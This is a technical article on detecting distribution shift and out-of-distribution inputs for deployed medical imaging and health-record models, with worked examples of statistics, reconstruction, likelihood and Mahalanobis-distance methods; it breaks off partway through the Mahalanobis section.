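# Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deployed Medical AI: Monitoring Inputs, Latent Features and Input-Target Relationships

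## What changes after a medical AI model is deployed, and what a monitor can see

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing when a machine-learning model has received data unlike the data used to build it. Developers fit and test a medical model on one collection of patients, images or records (the development data), and hospitals later run it on different people with different machines. Developers usually assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of cases appear in the same proportions. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) warn in *OpenMIBOOD*, a benchmark of detection methods for medical images, that a model often gives wrong answers with high confidence when this assumption fails.

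A hospital cannot simply track a deployed model's accuracy, because new clinical cases arrive without the correct answers, which makes performance hard or impossible to assess (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). In medical AI, a monitor is a set of checks that runs alongside the model and uses information the hospital already has to look for problems.

### One classifier, four changes

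Suppose a hospital runs a chest X-ray classifier. The model is locked, meaning its developers fixed its parameters before release and it does not learn from new cases. It takes a frontal X-ray of an adult and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia and the probability that the patient will die within 30 days.

A routing error sends a child's X-ray to the model, which was developed without data from children. Months later, the radiology department replaces its scanner, and images of similar patients now have a different contrast. In winter, an outbreak doubles the share of patients with pneumonia from 10% to 20%. Finally, the hospital adopts a new drug that saves many patients with severe pneumonia who would previously have died, though their X-rays on admission look the same as before.

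The drug example has real counterparts. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022), which presents a monitoring system for chest X-ray models, describes how a model that predicts death from the X-rays of COVID-19 patients may stop working as treatment advances. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a mortality model trained before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk of death afterwards.

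### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write X for the input (the image) and Y for the target (pneumonia or not, death or survival). The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of image and target occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

$P(X)$ describes which images arrive, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of the target given an image, which the classifier is trained to estimate. $P(Y)$ is the prevalence of the disease or outcome. $P(X \mid Y)$ describes what images look like in patients with and without pneumonia, for example.

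Any change in P(X,Y) is a distribution shift, or drift if it unfolds over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines the main kinds by what changes and what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. The paper's example is a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic for both. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds scanners and imaging protocols as common causes.

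The new scanner fits this definition only if the same image still implies the same probability of disease. Suppose the new machine gives healthy lungs a faint haze that indicated fluid on the old one. The same image then implies a different probability of disease, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed too. Castro and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a variable for the patient's real anatomy and treating the image as a measurement of it. They call it population shift when the patients' anatomy changes and acquisition shift when the measurement does. A model can fail even under pure covariate shift, because its developers fitted it only where they had data, with no guarantee of how it behaves elsewhere.

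Under label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. In the outbreak, for example, more patients have pneumonia, but it looks no different on an X-ray. The correct probability of pneumonia for a given image still changes. If a shadow is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, then at a prevalence of 10% the odds of pneumonia given the shadow are 1/9 × 9 = 1, a probability of 50%. At a prevalence of 20%, the odds are 1/4 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%, but the locked classifier still returns 50%.

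Published definitions of label shift differ on which conditional distribution stays fixed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) states that label shift preserves $P(Y \mid X)$. The standard definition instead holds $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that $P(Y \mid X)$ may then change.

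Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between input and target. The new drug causes concept shift for the mortality output, because patients with the same X-ray now have a lower risk of death. It causes no shift for the pneumonia output, so whether an event is a concept shift depends on the prediction. Changes in how the target is defined can also cause concept shift. Guan and colleagues mention new clinical guidelines that give the same patient a different label. Taken literally, the definition of concept shift also includes the outbreak, because a change in prevalence changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too. The terms can be kept distinct by using "concept shift" only for changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ that a new prevalence alone does not explain.

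Terminology varies between papers. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call any change in $P(X,Y)$ concept drift. They distinguish "real" drift, where $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, from "virtual" drift, where only $P(X)$ changes. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift or prevalence shift. Huang and colleagues classify the vaccination example as "data shift", although it is a concept shift by the formulas above.

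Which of the two splits is more natural for a task depends on where the labels come from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A label that a radiologist assigns by looking at the image would be, but a laboratory result would not, because the disease causes both the result and the appearance of the lungs. With laboratory labels, one should expect changes in prevalence or in how the disease manifests in the body. If annotators supply the labels, changes in the patient population and in the annotators' habits are more likely.

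The right repair depends on what changed. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, a hospital can often correct for a changed prevalence by recalibrating the model's outputs, whereas a new scanner requires harmonising the images or retraining part of the model. Recalibrating for prevalence when a new scanner caused the change may make the probabilities worse. Yet the two causes can alter the outputs in similar ways, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Someone therefore also needs to know when the hospital changes scanners.

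### One unusual case, or a changed population

Hospital staff can use a monitor to check whether a single case is unusual or whether the population of cases has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers both. Its examples show why single cases need attention. A classifier that can only answer "normal" or "pneumonia" will give one of those answers for an X-ray of a knee. Mislabelled CT examinations can also send the wrong images to a model.

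Guan and colleagues define an anomalous case as an input that occurs in current practice but lies outside the support of the development distribution, the range of inputs that distribution can produce. Nobody can write down this range for X-rays, so practical methods estimate how far a case lies from known examples. To detect a change in the population, a monitor tests the hypothesis that inputs from a reference period and a current window have the same P(X). It computes a measure δ of the discrepancy between the two sets and raises an alarm if δ exceeds a limit ε.

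Checks on single cases and checks on the population detect different changes, so neither replaces the other. During the outbreak, each X-ray could have come from the development data, and only the mix of X-rays shows the change. A single child among a thousand adults barely affects the population's statistics, but the model's output for that child may be worthless. When one case is flagged, the hospital can withhold the output and send the image to a radiologist, while an alarm about the population should prompt an investigation of the scanner, the patients or the model.

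Populations also change at different speeds. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish sudden, gradual and recurrent change, in which an earlier state returns. The arrival of the scanner is sudden, the spread of a new drug from ward to ward is gradual, and the return of pneumonia each winter is recurrent. If the comparison data come only from summer, the monitor will raise an alarm every winter.

### In-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

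An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the development data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the development data, while far-OOD inputs barely resemble it. Covariate-shifted ID inputs, which have the same possible labels as the development data but a different appearance, fall between ID and OOD.

Gutbrod and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a model that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on one type of brain MRI scan. Scans of this type from a scanner excluded from training are covariate-shifted ID. Scans of brains with stroke lesions or large tumours are near-OOD, and MRI scans of the heart or abdomen are far-OOD. For the chest X-ray classifier, images from the new scanner are covariate-shifted ID, an image of an adult chest with a disease absent from the development data is near-OOD, and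 the knee image is far-OOD.

The borders come from work on ordinary photographs and do not fit medicine well. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of such photographs, classifies images by their label, so a blurry picture of a dog still counts as ID. By that rule, a CT scan of an Alzheimer's patient would be ID for the MRI model, although loss of brain tissue is harder to see on CT. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore class an input as near-OOD when its context differs so much that one can reasonably expect unreliable classification. The child's X-ray is also better described as near-OOD, because few radiologists would trust an adult model on a toddler even though the possible labels are the same.

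Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate-shifted cases. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that treating them as OOD contradicts the aim of building models that generalise. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that medical training data are often too scarce for robust generalisation, and that telling such cases apart may then matter more. For a hospital, the answer can change over time. A flag on images from a new scanner is useful until a local test shows that the classifier is still accurate on them, and after that it is a false alarm.

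### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors reduce an input x to one number, the OOD score S(x), which should be higher for more unusual inputs. The user sets a threshold λ, and the detector flags every case with S(x) ≥ λ. The developer needs a reference set, a stored collection of ID cases, to compute the score or set the threshold. In *CheXstray*, the reference set consists of examinations with known characteristics and known model performance. The reference set defines what counts as normal, so a monitor whose reference set includes children will not flag a patient as unusual for being a child.

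Researchers usually summarise a detector's quality by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID images score 1, 2 and 3, and two OOD images score 2.5 and 4. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 50%. The AUROC is also used to measure how well a classifier separates ill from healthy patients, so readers have to check which of the two a reported value measures.

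AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not measure how many false alarms staff will face. If 5 of 1,000 daily X-rays are OOD, and a threshold catches all 5 but also flags 5% of the ordinary images, staff receive about 50 false alarms a day along with the 5 correct ones.

### The signals, in the order in which they arrive

For each X-ray, information reaches the hospital in stages. The times below are typical of the imagined hospital and vary in practice.

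| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | With the file | Single children, new scanners, a changed mix of patients | Anything absent from the header or wrong in it |
| Raw input | With the file | Wrong body parts, changed contrast or exposure | Subtle changes in content |
| Latent features | Seconds later | Finer covariate shift, some near-OOD cases | Changes that the chosen network does not encode |
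| Model output | Seconds later | Label shift | Covariate shift unrelated to the task |
| Clinician's report | Hours or days later | Label shift, early signs of concept shift | Errors that the clinician shares with the model |
| Confirmed outcome | Days to months later | Concept shift, actual loss of accuracy | Anything more recent than the delay |

Metadata are the entries that accompany an image in DICOM, the standard file format of medical imaging. They include age, sex, view, manufacturer and device settings. Checking the age is the easiest way to stop the child's X-ray, provided that someone entered it correctly. A monitor that checks the pixels does not depend on that entry. Latent features are the vector of numbers that a layer of a neural network computes from the image. This vector is a compressed description of the image, and a monitor can compare it more easily than millions of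 pixels.

Latent features and outputs complement each other. Roschewitz and colleagues reason that a change in prevalence should directly change the distribution of outputs, because the model's task is to separate ill from healthy patients. A change of scanner may have little to do with that task, in which case detecting it requires comparing image features. Soin and colleagues combine metadata, latent features and outputs in one measure, and assume in their experiments that the relationship between image and disease stays fixed. Without an assumption like this, these signals are not enough, because the new drug leaves the X-rays unchanged, and therefore the features and outputs too.

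Clinicians' reports are the earliest signal that carries independent information about the target. Huang and colleagues suggest that clinicians report changes in their own practice and cases in which their diagnosis conflicts with the model's. A report that the ward has adopted a new drug could arrive weeks before any statistic changes. But these reports are imperfect labels. Castro and colleagues caution that a radiologist's conclusions may rest on blood tests or other results as well as on the image, so a disagreement with the model need not mean that the model misread the image.

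### Label delay

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome or diagnosis. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) considers a detector that checks for a fall in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and compares immediate labels with labels delayed by a week, a month and a year. Even a very sensitive detector of this kind cannot respond to patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

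The chest X-ray classifier's two outputs can be checked after different delays. A laboratory test may confirm pneumonia within days, but the mortality prediction needs 30 days of follow-up. If the hospital introduces the drug on 1 March, it will not know the outcomes of all March patients until 30 April. Deaths are recorded as they happen, but survival is recorded only after the full 30 days, so an earlier tally of completed cases would overstate the death rate and could hide the drug's benefit.

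Labels also cost money, since many require an expert to reread images. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) discusses avoiding both cost and delay by using surrogate labels, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or an earlier outcome (for example, readmission within 30 days instead of 90). For the mortality output, death within 7 days could be a surrogate for death within 30. A surrogate helps only while it keeps its relationship to the outcome that matters. A drug that postponed deaths from the first week to the third would lower 7-day mortality but leave 30-day mortality unchanged.

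## Checks on the raw input: metadata, simple statistics and reconstruction

Checks on the raw input need neither labels nor access to the deployed model, so they are practical for commercial products, whose internals hospitals often cannot inspect. The simplest checks compare header entries or laboratory values with written rules. More elaborate ones compare the distribution of a variable with that of the reference set, or use a second neural network trained to model the appearance of the development images.

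### Rules on the image header

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of five radiology societies, recommends using the DICOM header to check whether examinations meet the manufacturer's specification for input data. A hospital could turn such a specification into the following rules for the adult chest X-ray classifier.

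| Header entry | Rule | Example of an unsuitable image that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Must be an X-ray | An X-ray of a knee |
| Body part | Must be the chest | A knee X-ray filed under a chest order |
| View | Must be frontal | A side view registered as frontal |
| Age | Must be at least 18 years | A child with the wrong date of birth |
| Manufacturer and model | Must be on the list of tested devices | A tested device after a software update |

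A program applies the rules to each file and withholds the model's output if the file fails any of them. A missing entry should count as a failure, because a file with an empty header might otherwise pass.

Software can also misread a correct header. DICOM stores age as three digits and a letter for the unit, so "018M" means 18 months. A program that drops the letter will treat this toddler as an 18-year-old and accept the image. Calculating the age from the dates of birth and examination would catch this mistake. Detecting errors in the header itself requires checking the pixels. Zamzmi and colleagues, for example, trained a network to recognise CT slices in the wrong orientation from the image alone.

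Strict rules also block suitable images, such as an adult chest X-ray whose body-part entry is blank. Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to analyse the cases that a model did not process, because they may indicate a fault in acquisition or data transfer.

A hospital can also use headers to record its mix of scanners, protocols and patients when it accepts a model, and re-evaluate the model when that mix changes. Brady and colleagues imagine a model for bleeding in the brain whose accuracy has fallen. Sorting its results by header entries shows that the loss is limited to one CT machine and began after a software upgrade.

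### Missing values, units and codes

Health-record models take tables as input, and a hospital can write a schema for each table listing the expected columns with their units, permitted codes, plausible ranges and usual share of missing values. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) lists changes that can shift laboratory data after deployment, including new reagent lots, analysers, coding practices and sampling procedures. It is a viewpoint article and does not measure how often each change occurs or how much harm it does.

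A range check catches some unit errors. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is often near 1 in milligrams per decilitre and near 88 in micromoles per litre, so a value of 88 in a column of milligrams per decilitre is almost certainly in the wrong unit. Unit errors are harder to catch for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, because a value of 5 is plausible in both milligrams per litre, where it is unremarkable, and milligrams per decilitre, where it indicates marked inflammation. A range check can't detect this error from a single value, but the column's median will change tenfold.

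Changes to diagnosis codes can make a variable disappear. When US hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, the code for pneumonia without a specified organism changed from 486 to J18.9. A model that relies on 486 would find no such patients after the switch. Checking incoming codes against a list of permitted codes exposes the problem on the first day, but it can go unnoticed if a program converts unknown codes to "no pneumonia" without raising an error.

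The monitor should also count missing values before the program fills them in. Many programs replace a missing result with the median of the development data, so if the hospital stops ordering a test, the filled-in values look like ordinary results.

Changes of assay (the laboratory's method of measurement) are the hardest to catch with a schema, because names, units and ranges can all stay the same. Li and Plebani warn that even then, a model may lose accuracy on another method or platform. Suppose a new assay returns values 10% higher for the same blood. A result of 50 now corresponds to about 45 on the old scale, so the same input implies a different risk. A laboratory can measure the difference by running the same samples on both assays, then convert the new values before they reach the model.

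### Comparing one variable with its reference

Range checks judge single values, while a change in a variable's distribution calls for a comparison of two sets of cases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic does this for a continuous variable such as age. Let $F_{ref}(x)$ be the share of reference patients with a value of at most x, and $F_{cur}(x)$ the same share among current patients. The statistic is the largest gap between these two curves:

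$$D = \max_x \left| F_{ref}(x) - F_{cur}(x) \right|$$

It is 0 when the two sets have identical distributions and 1 when their values do not overlap at all.

The population stability index instead divides the variable into bands. With $p_i$ as the share of reference patients in band i and $q_i$ as the current share, it is

$$PSI = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Each term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the chest X-ray department now receives older patients:

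| Age | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 × ln 0.5 = 0.069 |
| 40 to 64 | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln 0.9 = 0.005 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 45% | 0.15 × ln 1.5 = 0.061 |

The index is 0.135. Credit scorers conventionally treat values below 0.1 as stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and higher values as a large one. These limits have no particular connection to a medical model's accuracy, and they aren't adjusted for sample size. With ten bands and 100 patients in each set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18 when nothing has changed. An empty band makes the logarithm infinite, so users merge bands or add a small constant to each share.

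For the same patients, 70% of the reference set and 55% of the current set are younger than 65, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is at least 0.15. At the 5% level, a gap is significant if it reaches about 0.19 with 100 patients in each set, but only 0.019 with 10,000. A large hospital will therefore get significant results for differences too small to matter, while a small clinic may miss important ones, so the size of the gap is often more informative than its p-value.

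For categorical variables such as sex or imaging view, the chi-square statistic sums (observed count − expected count)² / expected count over all categories. It grows with the number of patients even if each category's share stays the same. For example, the age bands above give 26 for 200 current patients and 260 for 2,000. Comparisons over time therefore need samples of equal size.

All these statistics treat variables separately. If most older patients used to be women and most older patients are now men, the overall distributions of age and sex may both be unchanged, and only a multivariate test would detect the change.

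### Intensity histograms and texture

An intensity histogram is a simple summary of an image that gives the share of pixels at each brightness level. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a basic histogram detector for 3D scans. The detector computes the mean and standard deviation of each of 4,096 histogram bins over the training scans, then checks whether any bin in a new scan is more than four standard deviations above its mean. This detects artificial regions filled with a single shade of grey but, according to the paper, no other kind of anomaly. Masking the area around the brain produced a spike in every brain scan's histogram, but the spike never triggered the detector because its height varied so much in the training data.

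Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, use the whole histogram. Their method has four steps:

1. Resample every scan to the same voxel size (a voxel is a 3D pixel), cut off extreme intensities and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the share of voxels in each intensity bin, which gives a vector e(x) for scan x.
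3. Shorten the vector with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated bins with a smaller set of combinations. The method keeps 99.99% of the variance.
4. Use the distance to the most similar training scan as the OOD score:

$$S(x) = \min_{x_{tr}} \lVert \tilde e(x) - \tilde e(x_{tr}) \rVert$$

Here $\tilde e$ is the shortened vector and $x_{tr}$ runs over the training scans. An earlier paper on the method, *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), reports second place in the whole-scan track of the 2022 Medical Out-of-Distribution Challenge.

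A histogram contains no information about position, so turning an X-ray upside down does not change its histogram. Texture statistics capture some of this information. A grey-level co-occurrence matrix counts how often each pair of brightness levels occurs in neighbouring pixels. A chessboard and an image that is half black and half white have the same histogram, but black and white pixels meet at the edge of every square on the chessboard and along only one line in the other image.

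### When simple image statistics are enough

Vasiliuk and colleagues compared their histogram method with six others, most of which use a segmentation network (which outlines a structure in the scan). The two ID sets were chest CT scans with lung nodules and brain MRI scans with a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve. The table gives the percentage of OOD scans missed when the threshold accepts 95% of ID scans, where random guessing would miss 95%.

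| Change | Histogram | Network features | Network trained on artificial anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT: head instead of chest | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| CT: abdomen instead of chest | 51 | 13 | 56 |
| CT: patients with COVID-19 | 54 | 75 | 51 |
| CT: other scanners and protocols | 88 | 89 | 73 |
| MRI: other scanners and protocols | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| MRI: simulated patient movement | 0 | 58 | 73 |
| Average of 6 CT tests | 43 | 42 | 36 |
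| Average of 7 MRI tests | 8 | 21 | 41 |

The histogram had the best average across CT and MRI, but its lead came from the MRI tests. On CT it was no better than the two strongest deep methods, and it missed most of the scanner changes.

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about simple statistics in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, the journal version of the FDA control-chart study. They tried to separate chest X-rays from other medical images using the mean, standard deviation, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (weight of the tails) of the pixel intensities, and then texture statistics from co-occurrence matrices. They judged both sets too weak and used features from neural networks instead.

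The two studies gave their detectors different amounts of information. Four summary numbers retain little of the information in a histogram. For example, an image with half its pixels at 0.25 and half at 0.75 has the same mean, standard deviation and skewness as one with three quarters at 0.5 and an eighth each at 0 and 1, but their full histograms clearly differ. Zamzmi and colleagues also flagged values more than three standard deviations from the ID mean, which is a wide limit when ordinary images vary a lot.

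The reference sets probably also affected the results. Zamzmi and colleagues used 112,120 chest X-rays that varied in exposure and positioning. The MRI reference set had only 239 scans from one type of scanner, so even a small change in intensity stood out. CT intensities have a standard physical scale, yet the histogram did worse on CT than on MRI, which suggests that a narrow reference set helped more than a standard scale. Vasiliuk and colleagues interpret the near-perfect results as a sign that some of their tests contain trivial intensity changes.

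Simple statistics were also compared with a stronger method on the chest X-ray task, where the best network features flagged 98% of the other images and only about 1% of the chest X-rays. In the 3D study, the best existing deep method missed 31% of OOD scans on average. Running the full-histogram method on the X-ray data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the statistics themselves. Since a histogram takes very little computation, a hospital can try it on its own images before investing in a network.

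### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. The encoder turns image x into a short vector z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction $\hat x$. Developers train both parts on ID images to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat x_j)^2$$

where n is the number of pixels. If four pixels have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the network returns 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the error is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0)/4 = 0.005. The developer computes this error for ID images that the network did not train on and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile. The monitor then flags any new image with a larger error.

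The method assumes that the network restores familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. An autoencoder trained on chest X-rays has learned to reproduce ribs and lungs, so it may turn a knee into a blurred, chest-like image with a large error. But it has also learned to reproduce edges and smooth gradients, which occur in every X-ray. A nearly blank image is therefore easy to restore even if the training set contained none, while a chest X-ray with many wires and tubes may have a large error because of its fine detail. Lengthening the vector z makes the network more likely to restore unfamiliar images well, since it can then copy almost anything, while shortening z increases the error on images from ordinary patients.

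Vasiliuk and colleagues left reconstruction methods out of their comparison. They cite a study of the limitations of autoencoders and the 2022 challenge, in which reconstruction methods did substantially worse than networks trained to find artificial anomalies. Some monitors keep the autoencoder but discard the reconstruction. In *CheXstray*, for example, Soin and colleagues compare the vectors z, because a single reconstruction error value contains much less information about the image.

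### Generative likelihood

A generative model estimates a probability density $p(x)$, which should be high for images like those in the development data. Some types, such as normalizing flows, calculate this density exactly by transforming the image step by step into simple random noise and tracking how much each step stretches or compresses the space. Developers train the model to maximize the total log-density of the training images. The OOD score of a new image is $-\log p(x)$, so improbable images should get high scores.

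Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this score measures the wrong quantity. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an image is OOD:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

A model trained on ID images estimates only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Nobody knows $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, because it depends on what goes wrong in the future.

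Their example uses single numbers instead of images. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A value of −3 gets a high OOD score because it is rare among ID cases, but it is about 3,000 times rarer among OOD cases. A perfect model of the ID values achieves an AUROC of 86%. A bad model that places the mean far below zero achieves 92%, because it ranks larger numbers as more unusual. Improving a model's description of the ID data can therefore make it a worse detector.

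Li and colleagues also cite several studies in which generative models gave OOD images a higher likelihood than ID images. One reason is that the point of highest density need not resemble a typical case. In an image of 10,000 independent, normally distributed pixels, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest when every pixel is 0, which is a uniform grey image. A typical image has a log-density about 5,000 lower, although uniform images practically never occur in this distribution. Real pixels are not independent, but a similar effect remains because each pixel in a smooth image is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the model can assign the image a high density. An almost empty X-ray from a failed exposure may therefore receive a higher likelihood than any X-ray that shows a chest.

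Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows of different sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect pictures of animals and vehicles. The flows that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better detectors. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, also failed when they used its training loss as the score. One remedy is to flag images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. This would catch the empty X-ray, but Li and colleagues caution that a "typical" likelihood can be defined in several ways, which can lead to very different results.

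### CheXstray: one measure from several sources

*CheXstray* was an early attempt to combine such checks for medical images. When Soin and colleagues presented it in 2022, they wrote that existing monitoring tools could not handle images. Unlike the other checks in this group, the system needs the deployed model's outputs, but not its internals.

Each day, the system compares the examinations from the past 30 days with a reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for continuous variables, including the autoencoder's vector, and the chi-square statistic for categorical variables such as sex and view. Because both statistics depend on sample size, the system draws 2,500 examinations at random with replacement, repeats this 20 times and averages the results. Soin and colleagues ignored the p-values, which they found noisy and inconsistent.

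The statistics have different scales, so the system standardises them before adding them up:

$$MMC(\omega) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \frac{\hat\psi_i(\omega) - \zeta_i}{\eta_i}$$

Here ω is the 30-day window and $\hat\psi_i$ is the averaged statistic for variable i. Its mean $\zeta_i$ and standard deviation $\eta_i$ come from windows in the validation data. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the correlation between that statistic and the classifier's accuracy. The developers estimate this correlation from labelled validation windows with some deliberately difficult cases added. Reversing the signs makes a lower total indicate more drift.

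Soin and colleagues tested the system on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, using 2013 data as the reference and 2014 data to simulate deployment. They report that the combined measure agreed with changes in the classifier's AUROC, but the tests favoured it. In one, they replaced the incoming X-rays with cases that the classifier had scored misleadingly, high for patients without a disease and low for patients with it. Selecting cases by score changes the distribution of the model's outputs, which is one of the things the system measures, whereas a real loss of accuracy may not change that distribution.

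In another test, Soin and colleagues simulated a broken filter by adding side views to the stream and later removing all frontal views. The headers still recorded the view correctly, so the system could detect the change from that entry alone. The test would have been harder if the headers had been wrong. They came closer to that by adding children's X-rays from a collection without metadata, so the system had only the images and the model's outputs.

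Combining the statistics into one number can also hide a change in one of them. If one of ten equally weighted variables moves three standard deviations from its mean and the others don't change, the average standardized value moves by only 0.3. Weights help if the variable affected the classifier's accuracy in the validation data, but a new type of failure may involve a variable that had no effect there. Showing the individual statistics next to the combined number lets staff see such a change and decide whether to check the scanner, the patients or the header first.

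## Measuring how far a case's latent features lie from the training data

CheXstray tests each number in the autoencoder's vector separately. A monitor can also treat a vector of latent features as a single point and measure how far it lies from the points of the development data. This distance gives each case an OOD score and can reveal an unusual combination of features even if each feature is unremarkable on its own.

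### From an image to a distance

The methods share four steps:

1. Run the reference set through a neural network and store the features from one layer, often the last one before the classification. The network can be the deployed model or a separate encoder.
2. Summarise the stored features, for example by their mean and covariance. Nearest-neighbour methods keep all of them.
3. Compute the score for ID cases that played no part in step 2, and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceeds.
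4. Compute the features and the score of each new case, and flag it if the score is beyond the threshold.

Many layers output a grid of values for each feature, called a feature map, with one value per image region. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) averages each map, so a layer with 512 maps gives a vector of 512 numbers.

As with reconstruction error, the threshold can be a percentile of the scores of ID cases, so the developer needs no OOD examples to set it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold this way for nearest-neighbour distances. If the developer calculates these distances between the stored cases themselves, the program must not count a case as its own neighbour.

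### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread. Let z be the feature vector of a new case, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the reference features. The squared distance is

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Suppose a network computes two features of a chest X-ray. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because both tend to be higher in larger patients. Two new images have the features (2, 2) and (2, −2). In ordinary (Euclidean) terms, both lie √8 ≈ 2.8 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

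$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$D^2(2,2) = \frac{4+4-7.2}{0.19} \approx 4.2, \qquad D^2(2,-2) = \frac{4+4+7.2}{0.19} = 80$$

The distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. If the features follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, 12% of ID images lie further out than the first image and practically none further out than the second. Checking each feature separately would not distinguish the two images.

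Rotating the axes gives the same result and shows where the difference comes from. The eigenvectors of Σ are directions in which the data vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance in its direction. If $l_j$ is the case's position along direction j, measured from the mean, then

$$D^2(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where d is the number of features. In the example, the direction (1, 1) has variance 1.9 and the direction (1, −1) has variance 0.1. Each image deviates in only one of them, by √8, which gives 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 and 8/0.1 = 80. The distance therefore gives the most weight to directions in which ID cases hardly vary.

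Using a single mean and covariance assumes that the reference features form one cluster. Suppose half the reference images come from portable machines and half from fixed machines, with values of some feature near −5 for the portable machines and near +5 for the fixed ones. An image with a value of 0 resembles neither group, but it lies at the mean.

### Class means and the relative distance

A classifier tends to separate its classes in feature space, which creates clusters of this kind. The usual version of the method therefore computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each class c and one covariance matrix from the deviations around these means. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

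$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^T, \qquad S(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

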